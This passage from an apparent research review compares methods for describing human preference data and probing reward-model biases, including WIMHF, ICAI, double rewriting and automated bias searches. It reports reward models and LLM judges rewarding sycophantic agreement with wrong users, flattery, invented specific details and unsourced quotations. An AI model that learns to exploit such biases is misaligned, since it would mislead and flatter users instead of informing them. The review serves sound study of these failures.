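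Suppose the first response won in three pairs, which the model scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the second won in two pairs, which it scored 0.5 and 0.3. Comparing each score in the first group with each in the second gives six comparisons. The score from the first group is higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The table compares a logistic regression on WIMHF's 32 features with one on the full response embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The last column is the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing (0.5) that the features achieve.

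| | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

This is impressive for a model that uses about four active features per pair. But the 93% for Chatbot Arena makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the reward model does worst on that dataset and so leaves less to explain.

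On HH-RLHF, most of the performance loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. The full embeddings fall 0.14 short of the reward model, and reducing them to 32 features loses another 0.06. The regression on embeddings uses only the responses, and adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. That makes sense for a dataset in which refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others, because a refusal feature gets the same weight whatever the prompt.

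None of these figures tests the descriptions, because the regression uses the numerical activations of all 32 features, including the dozen or so per dataset that WIMHF couldn't name reliably. The average correlation between a feature and its name is also only 0.33. Someone judging each pair from the names alone would almost certainly score below 0.672. The gap would be easy to measure by giving an LLM judge the names and fitting the same regression to its answers.

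ICAI's reconstruction accuracy tests the written principles, because the judge sees nothing else about the dataset. Clifford and colleagues measured it on held-out pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models. Accuracy averaged 64.5% over all 18 combinations and was lowest on Chatbot Arena, at about 60%. But they compared only different ways of applying a list of principles, and didn't include a judge without a list. In the earlier experiment on the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without one. So we can't tell how much the principles contributed to the 64.5%.

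Individual principles can look much more accurate on training pairs than they are. With DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles applied to at most about two of the 520 training pairs. The principles' median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs and 60% on the test pairs, and about half of them applied to no test pairs. Clifford and colleagues evidently did not apply ICAI's usual 10% threshold here, so their method readily selects principles that were correct on only two training pairs by chance.

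Predictive accuracy can also understate how useful a description is. Suppose a trait applies to 3% of pairs and points to the chosen response in 80% of them. Telling a judge about the trait would raise its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point if it would otherwise have guessed on those pairs. But if the trait is giving dangerous instructions, a developer would still want to know that annotators reward it.

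### Matching people's own reasons

In Community Alignment, annotators explained many of their choices, which Zhang and colleagues had told them to base only on their own opinion, not a rubric. WIMHF never uses these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could use them to check its descriptions. For each of 5,000 pairs, they gave GPT-5 the explanation and the names of the four features most active in the pair, and had it classify whether the annotator had mentioned any of them. GPT-5 labeled 60% of the explanations as matches, compared with 33% when it was given four random features that were inactive in the pair.

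The difference is far too large to be chance. But only one of the four features has to match. If the four matched independently, the 60% would imply that each active feature matches about 21% of explanations, compared with about 10% for each random feature. So a single active feature is about twice as likely to match as a random one, but it usually doesn't match.

The test also doesn't require the direction of a preference to match. Under the prompt printed in Movva and colleagues' preprint, GPT-5 judges only relevance, so the feature "does not discuss AI" matches an explanation from an annotator who loved the discussion of AI. The explanations are therefore stronger evidence that WIMHF finds differences people notice (measurable preferences) than that it gets their likes and dislikes right. Inactive features are also an easy baseline, since people seldom comment on something that hardly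 differs between the responses.

In one mismatch, an annotator chose a description of a paella restaurant in Barcelona and praised its local, sustainable ingredients, but WIMHF's top feature for the pair was "uses culturally specific or international framing". Responses that emphasise sustainability usually lose in this dataset, but that average hides cases like this one, where the annotator was choosing where to eat and counted sustainability in the response's favour.

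Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features that were statistically significant predictors. By median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right because the raters were asked whether a trait was clear and worth exploring further, and a false description can be both. The raters also had no competing list to compare with WIMHF's.

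Asking people which list they like better has a similar problem. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution based on people's stated reasons and values with one from ICAI. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the one based on reasons, though models trained on the two lists performed about equally on benchmarks. This result is useful to someone who wants a constitution that people endorse, but it is little evidence of which list better describes the data, because an accurate description of an ugly preference should be unpopular. People's approval of a principle also may not mean much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" without having thought about it, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may get different levels of support.

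### WIMHF against ICAI

The only direct comparison of WIMHF and ICAI comes from Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF. They ran ICAI with its original code and took each method's top ten traits on five datasets, including the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted how many traits significantly predicted the choice in a regression that also included length and the method's other nine traits. A second regression included both methods' traits, so each trait had to add predictive information beyond the other nineteen.

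| | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF clearly outperforms ICAI overall, although ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when the two methods' traits were compared directly. Part of WIMHF's lead may come from how the researchers measured the traits. An LLM judge scored ICAI's traits from their wording, while WIMHF's presumably entered the regression as the autoencoder's activations. Activations carry more information than the judge's three possible answers, and they can predict well even if the trait is poorly named.

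Significance is also a limited measure of usefulness. In a large dataset, a trait can be significant and make almost no difference to which response wins. A broad trait such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics" may cover as much as three narrow ones but count as only one trait. Movva and colleagues added a similar caveat in the final version of their paper, and suggest that the methods complement each other. ICAI tends to return broad principles, and WIMHF more specific patterns. They also note that none of ICAI's ten traits for Chatbot Arena covered the preferences for formatting or for unsafe responses, which WIMHF found to be among the strongest.

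ICAI can find the preference for formatting, however. In a larger study, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs and tested a hand-picked selection on about 13,000. "Provides a numbered list format" applied to 45.5% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and correctly predicted the preferred response in 62.3% of those, a win-rate change of about +25 points with no control for length. WIMHF's feature for headings, lists and bold text is active in 45% of pairs, with a change of +19 points at equal length. The two studies used different releases of the data and the traits aren't identical, so the match is partly luck. Still, I think two such different methods finding the same pattern at a similar strength is better evidence that the pattern exists than a count of significant traits.

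### A list of principles is not a decision rule

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, which shares two authors with ICAI, criticises how researchers interpret reconstruction accuracy. Clifford and colleagues divide reconstruction into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* (here a language model, not a person) decides which response each principle favours, and an *executor* turns these votes into a final choice. In ICAI the executor is an LLM judge with the whole list of principles in its prompt, and nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another.

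A list of principles can support different decisions if it has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose the list favours responses that include a specific example, are longer and sound friendlier. Response A includes an example, and response B is longer and friendlier. A majority vote among the principles picks B. Always following the most accurate principle that applies leads to A if the principle about examples has the best record. An LLM judge might pick either.

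To see how much this matters, Clifford and colleagues tested the same lists with five executors. Besides the judge and the two rules in the example, they used a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. The figures are averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and model.

| | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
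|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73% | 78% |
| Most accurate principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71% | 75% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 73% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67% | 75% |

The judge and the majority vote disagree on about 27% of pairs. Exactly one of them is right on each of these pairs, and the judge is 3.8 points more accurate overall, so it must be right in about 57% of the disagreements. The same calculation gives 52% when the principles come from ICAI+, the method that rewrites principles that nearly work.

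This supports the paper's interpretation that when the principles are narrow or vague, the judge applies its own criteria for a good response where they fall short, so some of the accuracy attributed to the list comes from the judge. With better principles, when the judge disagrees with the majority vote, it is barely more accurate than chance. A developer could then use the vote, which anyone can check by hand, and lose only about one point of accuracy.

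The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The judge may have had more information, because its prompt template includes the user's request, while the voting template contains only the two samples and the principles. The voting prompt also tells the model, when uncertain, to "choose the one that fits better overall", which encourages it to judge general quality when it should be voting on one trait.

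The decision tree's poor results have a mathematical explanation. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. A path through the tree can end in the answer "A" only if it includes at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, since otherwise the remaining votes could still change the result. That leaves at most $(d-1)/2$ votes open, so each endpoint covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the $2^{d-1}$ vote patterns in which A wins. Dividing $2^{d-1}$ by $2^{(d-1)/2}$ gives the bound.

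For 29 principles, a flowchart comes to 16,384 endpoints, while following the most accurate principle that applies takes only 59. If annotators' choices result from many weak considerations that add up, no short flowchart will reproduce their choices, however good the principles are.

### The same principle, read differently

The votes depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. When two models both marked an ICAI principle as applicable, their votes matched 72% of the time, compared with 73% for ICAI+ principles. When a single model applied the same principles repeatedly, its votes matched 81% of the time.

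Much of the disagreement between models is therefore noise. If each model has a usual reading of a principle and departs from it at random, these figures imply that two models' usual readings differ in about 14% of cases. Weak models also account for much of the disagreement. Pairs that include GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agree only 65% to 67% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agree with one another 78% to 80% of the time. I expect the problem to shrink as developers use stronger models, though this presumably won't make vague principles any clearer.

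A judge model may interpret a principle consistently but not as a person would expect. In the larger ICAI study, GPT-4o mini applied "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" to 97% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and the principle matched the chosen response in 57% of those. Surely fewer than 97% of pairs contain an overly long response, so the judge must usually have picked whichever response was longer. The result is evidence that these users lean towards longer answers, but someone who reads only the principle will conclude that they like padding. Another principle, "contains redundant information", applied to 13% of the pairs and matched the chosen response in only 40% of those, which suggests that they don't like padding.

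ICAI+ leaves these problems mostly in place. In a test with equal numbers of rewritten and unrewritten principles, the rewritten ones predicted choices better. But models agreed slightly less often on whether a rewritten principle applied (81% instead of 83%), probably because the added exceptions make it more complicated. The wider coverage of ICAI+ principles raised the judge's score by only one point, so a principle's coverage and accuracy are a poor guide to how much it adds to a list.

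### Why different lists fit equally well

On PRISM, DeepSeek's principles about relationships and GPT-4o mini's practical ones predicted new choices almost equally well. Clifford and colleagues selected these two runs because their accuracies matched, so the example shows that different principles can predict about equally well, but not how often this happens. There are good reasons to think it's common, though. Findeis and colleagues call it the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the many different models that can fit the same data about equally well.

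The main reason is that traits occur together. Suppose annotators care only about specificity, the more specific response wins 70% of the time, and it is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. Length will then predict the choice 66% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%). Only the remaining tenth of the pairs can separate the two explanations. In a test set of 128 pairs, the size that Clifford and colleagues used for AlpacaEval, that is about 13 pairs, of which the more specific response should win about nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more wins out of 13 about 13% of the time.

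More data would settle this case, but it would not help if the longer response were always the more specific one or if a trait were missing from both lists.

Using an LLM judge makes it even harder to tell from accuracy which list of traits reflects the annotators' reasons. The judge can predict many choices without any list, so two lists with little in common can score about the same as long as neither misleads it. Traits also come at different levels of detail. "Is more helpful", "gives more practical advice" and "lists the steps for booking a flight" could all be true of the same winning response, and we can't tell from accuracy which of them the annotator had in mind.

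Some researchers have responded by collecting more reasons for each choice. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation misses much of the nuance in complex decisions, so they have language models adopt several personas and debate each choice. This should produce a wider range of candidate principles. But if two personas offer reasons that predict the same choices, the labels can't be used to determine which reason is right. That would require pairs for which the two reasons predict different choices, and existing datasets often have few of them.

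A principle can therefore predict the labels well without describing the annotators' reasons, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that an undesirable principle that fits the data is still worrying, because a reward model might learn it from the labels even if no annotator intended it. They also warn that a list without harmful principles doesn't show that the data are harmless. Changing the responses that a reward model scores is a direct way to test whether it has learned a given principle.

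## Probing reward models by rewriting responses

The responses in a preference dataset are fixed, so the effects of traits that tend to occur together, such as emojis and length, are hard to separate. A reward model can score any text, so one can experiment by adding emojis to a response, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score rises.

Two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single trait are a *counterfactual pair*. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines the *bias strength* of a reward model $r$ for a trait $A$ as the average difference in score over many such pairs:

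$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,\, y_{A=1}) - r(x,\, y_{A=0})\,\big],$$

where $y_{A=1}$ is the version with the trait and $y_{A=0}$ the version without it. If adding a list changes the scores of three responses by +2, +0.5 and −1, the bias strength for lists is +0.5.

Reward models use different scales, so a bias strength of 2 can be large in one model and small in another. Some studies instead report how often the version with the trait scores higher. This makes models comparable but ignores the size of the effect, so a trait that always adds 0.01 points gets 100%.

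### When a rewrite changes more than the trait

Editing thousands of responses by hand is impractical, so researchers ask a language model to change one trait and nothing else. Language models don't follow this instruction perfectly; GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos in the texts it rewrites. If responses with a trait contain more typos, removing the trait also removes the typos, and a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize the trait.

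*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting every response twice. If a response has the trait, the language model removes it and then puts it back. If not, the model adds it and then removes it. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. The model corrects typos in both, so the effect of the correction cancels out.

The researchers tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 when that version was rewritten to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over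 the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the trait. Correcting typos meets the first condition, but many other changes probably don't. For example, a model tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and cut information when it shortens one. The longer version then contains more information either way, so the difference doesn't cancel.

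Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Longer responses still scored higher in those data, but apparently more because of other features that usually accompany length than because of length itself. A chatbot trained on these scores could still learn to write longer answers, since it can add those features too.

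As another remedy, Wang and colleagues repeat the experiment with rewriting models from three companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For requests for TikTok ideas, one candidate trait was using long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines. GPT-5 mini's rewrites raised the reward model's score by 6.4 points, more than for any other trait they tested. Claude's and Grok's rewrites raised it by only 0.3 and 1.0, so the trait failed the test. GPT-5 mini must have changed something else that raised the score.

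Using several rewriters doesn't help with a mistake they all make. If all three correct typos, they will all give the same wrong answer. Double rewriting can cancel a shared habit but can't show when one model's rewrites are odd, so it would make sense to use both methods. Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original response, which saves money but leaves the effects of shared habits in the result.

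### Where reward models and people disagree

Researchers can also show counterfactual pairs to people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five traits common in chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each trait by double rewriting, and three people judged each pair. They then tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges.

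The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists. People were split about evenly on sycophancy. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but the LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

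A reward model that picks the jargon-filled version 48% of the time has almost no preference for or against jargon. The gap between reward models and people exists because people dislike jargon and the reward models haven't learned to penalize it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models' preferences differed from the majority vote of the three people in 39% of pairs. Much of this disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. They measured agreement among the three people by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which gave 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length. Three people voting at random would average 75%. On these traits, the majority vote for a single pair is close to random, and even an excellent reward model would often differ from it. The overall rates are more reliable, and the gap between 60% and 34% for length is too large to be chance.

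The vagueness result also needs some caution because three of the researchers did the voting themselves. The questions were about language-processing research, which ordinary crowdworkers couldn't judge. The researchers agreed with each other more than the voters on any other trait did, but they also knew what the study was about.

### Length, doubt and agreement in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so people didn't have to judge which response was better.

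The length test used school maths problems. Each had a wrong solution of about 180 words, a correct one of about 170, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480. A reward model should choose the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. The DeBERTa model chose it more often when it was padded, which is the familiar length bias. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the model that wrote the padded versions was small and may have introduced repetition or mistakes.

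The reward models in Bharadwaj's study mostly gave longer answers higher scores, but they came from an earlier generation and scored answers to everyday questions. The pattern therefore holds for some models on some tasks, and anyone who needs to know whether a particular model shows it would need to test that model.

Fein and colleagues tested expressions of doubt without a rewriting model, by putting each answer into one of two fixed sentences, "The answer is…" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The two versions differ only in the words that express doubt, so the result is unusually easy to interpret. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. Adding doubt only to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average.

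To test for sycophancy, they kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the model's top-ranked answer matched the suggested one.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
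| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models used the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and they differ by seven points in each column. AllenAI's model almost always favored the user's answer when it was right, but switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa often switched away from the correct answer even when the user had suggested it, so some of its 63% is probably due to instability rather than deference.

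Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected scores, and that scores correlated weakly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The second finding has the same weakness as an attribute audit because it comes from existing responses, and those typical of one model may simply be better.

### Searching for traits that nobody listed

In both of these studies, the researchers picked the traits to test. Wang and colleagues automated this choice as well, searching for traits that they call biases. A trait is a bias if it raises a reward model's score (a bias strength above zero) but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the trait less than half the time.

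They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major benchmark of reward models, on 20 topics ranging from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. For each topic, the search works like this:

1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes traits. The researchers reverse the scores, so the model thinks it is listing the faults of bad answers when it is really listing traits of highly scored ones.
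3. A rewriter adds each trait to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
4. The traits with the best combination of a high bias strength and a low opinion from the judge survive. A language model proposes variations on them, and the testing starts again, for five rounds.
5. All three rewriters test the survivors on new prompts. The researchers remove duplicates and anything people wouldn't mind, then run a final test on prompts the search has never used.

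Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test, and ten passed. The table shows six of the ten, with the range of results across the three rewriters.

| Topic | Trait | Bias strength | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
| The model's consciousness | explains terms in brackets | +1.5 to +2.2 | 26–39% |
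| Made-up events | quotes a named official without a source | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Political opinions | puts three spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| The model's consciousness | claims to learn continuously from interactions | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Conspiracy theories | encourages gathering evidence | −0.2 to +2.1 | 11–55% |

The triple spaces are the strangest result but also one of the most convincing, because extra spaces add no content, the three rewriters gave similar results and the judge almost never approved. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so the language model couldn't have found the trait by reading them. One answer happened to contain a typo, and the search moved from spelling errors to repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces. The first two traits lowered the score, but the search drops only some of its weaker candidates in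 each round, so it kept these two long enough to derive the later ones from them.

The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.4 points for conspiracy theories but lowered it by 3.7 for workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive for 11 topics and clearly negative for seven. The average over all 20 is +0.07, so a study that pooled the topics would have missed these effects. The bias strength for lists also varied with the type of prompt, from about zero on a broad mix to +2.3 on requests for how-to guides.

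Wang and colleagues suspected that the unsourced quotations were one case of a broader problem, so they also tested a trait they wrote themselves, specific but false details about an event that never happened. Its bias strength was +2.5, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time. The reward model can't look up whether an event took place, and specific answers are usually better than vague ones, so it may be rewarding specificity even when all the details are invented.

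Some of the other results are weaker than "ten confirmed" suggests. A trait passed if at least two of the three rewriters showed an effect on the reward model and at least two showed one on the judge, but they didn't have to be the same two. For "encourages gathering evidence", Claude's rewrites raised the reward model's score, but the judge slightly preferred them too. The judge disliked Grok's rewrites, but they didn't raise the score. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites both raised the score and were disliked by the judge. The same is true of a trait about explaining how unethical behaviour gets discovered.

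Many of the original answers were also very short. In one example from the paper, a user asks for confirmation that Tupac is alive in Cuba, and the model replies that it can't help and asks whether there is anything else. Adding a sentence about mental health support makes such an answer much longer and gives it some content. The reward model may give bare refusals low scores, in which case almost any extra sentence would raise the score. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

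### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to find out what their search misses. They chose three traits that a program can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the score of every response with a given trait, mixed in random noise, and checked whether the language model proposed that trait from the responses and scores.

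It usually succeeded when a fair share of the answers had the trait and a fair share didn't, but tended to fail when the trait was very rare or nearly universal. The proposers in description methods also miss rare traits, and a trait that appears in every answer can't explain why some score higher. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so the figures are imprecise.

The model also proposed the right trait when noise almost hid the bonus, which suggests that its proposals don't depend much on the scores. Headings, lists and "Sure" are well-known chatbot habits, and a language model asked what might distinguish some answers could mention them without evidence. The test therefore probably overstates how well this step would find an unfamiliar trait.

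Repeated rounds of variation can make up for some of this, as the triple spaces show. Wang and colleagues compared searches that tested 320 traits in total over one, three or five rounds. Searches with more rounds generally found stronger and more varied biases, although the team ran each version only once. Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no candidates for the final test. The reward model may have no such biases on those topics, or the search may have missed them.

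### Training a model to explain scores

The search by Wang and colleagues returns general traits for a topic, but a developer may want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a fixed list of 15 traits, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each trait, GPT-4o rewrites the winning response to make it worse or the losing one to make it better, and the researchers check whether the preference flips.

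In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. The winning response scored lower but still won after GPT-4o made it vaguer, and it lost after GPT-4o made it encourage cheating. Whether an edit changes the winner depends on how close the two scores were originally, because a small edit can flip a narrow win but not a clear one. Flips across many comparisons can show which traits a reward model is sensitive to, but a single flip is less informative than the change in score.

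*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a small language model trained to write explanations. The model first learns to imitate traits that GPT-4o proposed for several thousand pairs. It then proposes its own traits for new pairs, and another model tests each one. A trait passes if the score rises when the trait is added to the lower-scoring response and falls when it is removed from the higher-scoring one. Traits that pass become the chosen examples for DPO training, and the rest become the rejected ones.

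The two-way test has an advantage over only adding the trait, because the removal test will fail if the rewriter improves everything it touches. But the two-way test doesn't control for length when adding a trait means adding text and removing it means cutting text. Almost any trait could then pass if the reward model scores longer answers higher.

For each of three reward models, He and colleagues measured how often traits passed both tests on 300 new pairs. The results in this table are for their smallest explainer, which has 4 billion parameters.

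| | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer, after learning from scores | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Learning from the scores clearly helps, and a small model outperforms the larger one it first learned to imitate. But more than half of its explanations still fail, even though the standard is low. Any change in the expected direction counts, however small, so a quarter of the traits would pass both tests if edits moved scores at random.

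The contrastive explanations pass even less often. On the first reward model, they passed the adding test 27% of the time and the removal test 28% of the time, although random changes would pass 50% of the time. Chance alone can't explain so many failures. Many traits probably failed because they weren't clearly present in one response and absent from the other, which is often the case for a broad trait like "clarity". The comparison is also a little unfair to Jiang and colleagues, since GPT-4o picked three traits from their list in advance, whereas their own method tests all 15 before drawing a conclusion.

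RewardExplainer may partly be learning to name concrete differences that a rewriter can edit, which would help with any reward model. To find out how much it learns about a particular reward model, He and colleagues could take an explainer trained on one model and test it on another.

Individual explanations can still be informative. In one pair, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. Both responses are wrong, but the higher-scoring one works through the problem in steps to reach 24, while the other just states that v is 4. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the reward model scores step-by-step solutions higher. Removing the steps from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the other raised its score by 1.3. The reward model therefore scores responses higher for showing steps even when the work is wrong.

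General lists of traits are less useful. He et al. merged the explanations from 100 pairs into 15 traits that RM-Mistral-7B favours. One is answering plainly with little extra commentary, and another is expanding beyond the question with background and broader implications. Both are probably true of some pairs, but a developer can't use them together to predict what the model will prefer next. A separate list of six suspected biases includes padding, prestigious-sounding language and assertive wording. The explainer's prompt already mentions unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, so the explainer didn't find these biases entirely unprompted.

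### From the reward model back to the annotators

When a researcher rewrites a response and the reward model's score rises, the rewrite caused the rise. Annotators' labels almost never allow such a firm conclusion. If the rewrite changed only the intended trait, that trait is a cause of the score, regardless of any hidden correlations in the training data.

But the cause is inside the reward model, and the experiment involves neither the annotators nor their labels. For example, if the responses in the training data were like those that Wang and colleagues sampled, practically none had three spaces between words, so annotators had no chance to reward triple spaces and the dataset contains no measurable preference about them. The reward model must then have acquired this quirk some other way, perhaps from the language model it started as.

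Reinforcement learning can reward only what a chatbot tries, so a chatbot that never writes triple spaces won't learn that the reward model favors them. False details are a much more likely problem, because language models produce them even without being rewarded for it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of training data from the Skywork collection. When only one response was a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models turn such imbalances into exaggerated preferences. This is plausible for lists, since the reward models chose the list in about 90% of the rewritten pairs. However, people liked the lists in those pairs just as much, so the reward models may have learned the preference correctly from labels that understated it.

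The three measurements are less consistent for jargon. It has a slight positive association with preference in the training labels and almost no effect on the reward models' scores, but the people in the experiment clearly dislike it. One likely explanation is that technical terms in the training data often appear in expert, detailed answers, and the annotators preferred those answers for their expertise. In the experiment, the two versions differ only in wording, so people could reject the jargon without losing any content. The people in the experiment were also not the ones who labelled the training data, and the two groups may have different tastes. Separating these explanations would require showing the rewritten pairs to the original annotators.

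## How closely a reward model mirrors its training data

Training a reward model on preference data and running rewriting experiments on it may not show what the annotators rewarded. Reward models learn some of the recorded choices without learning the preference behind them, and they inherit other preferences from the language model they start from. If they reproduced the preferences in the data faithfully, nobody would need to describe the data separately.

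### Learning the choice without the preference

A reward model may predict an annotator's choice because it has learned a general preference, or only because it saw that very pair in training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, told the two apart by measuring *counterfactual memorisation*. This is how much more probability reward models give to the recorded choice if they trained on the pair:

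$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

Suppose models trained on a pair give the annotator's choice an average probability of 0.90, and models that never saw the pair give it 0.35. The difference is 0.55, so the models have mostly memorised this choice. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 scores only 0.02 because the models can predict the choice without having seen it. A pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.28 gets the same score, but because the models fail to learn the choice even when trained on it. The score doesn't distinguish these two cases, so the researchers also analysed the averages separately.

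The researchers used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on different selections of annotators, so that 20 models were trained on any given pair and five weren't. Each model was trained for three passes through its data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after the first (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment). The extra passes encourage memorisation, so a typical reward model probably memorises less than these did. The results are therefore more informative about which pairs a model memorises than about how much it memorises. A smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

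To explain why memorisation scores differ between pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 properties of each response, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about annotators and models. They then trained a small network to predict the scores and calculated how much each property contributed.

The models memorised pairs most when people clearly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would predict these easy cases from general rules and memorise only hard ones. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. PRISM's annotators scored every response from 1 to 100, and the training objective used the gaps between these scores, so the pattern there may partly come from the objective. Community Alignment has no such scores, so the researchers had to estimate the gaps from prompts that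 several people had answered, and the dataset supplied shared prompts only about 2% of the time.

### Who wrote the response, and who judged it

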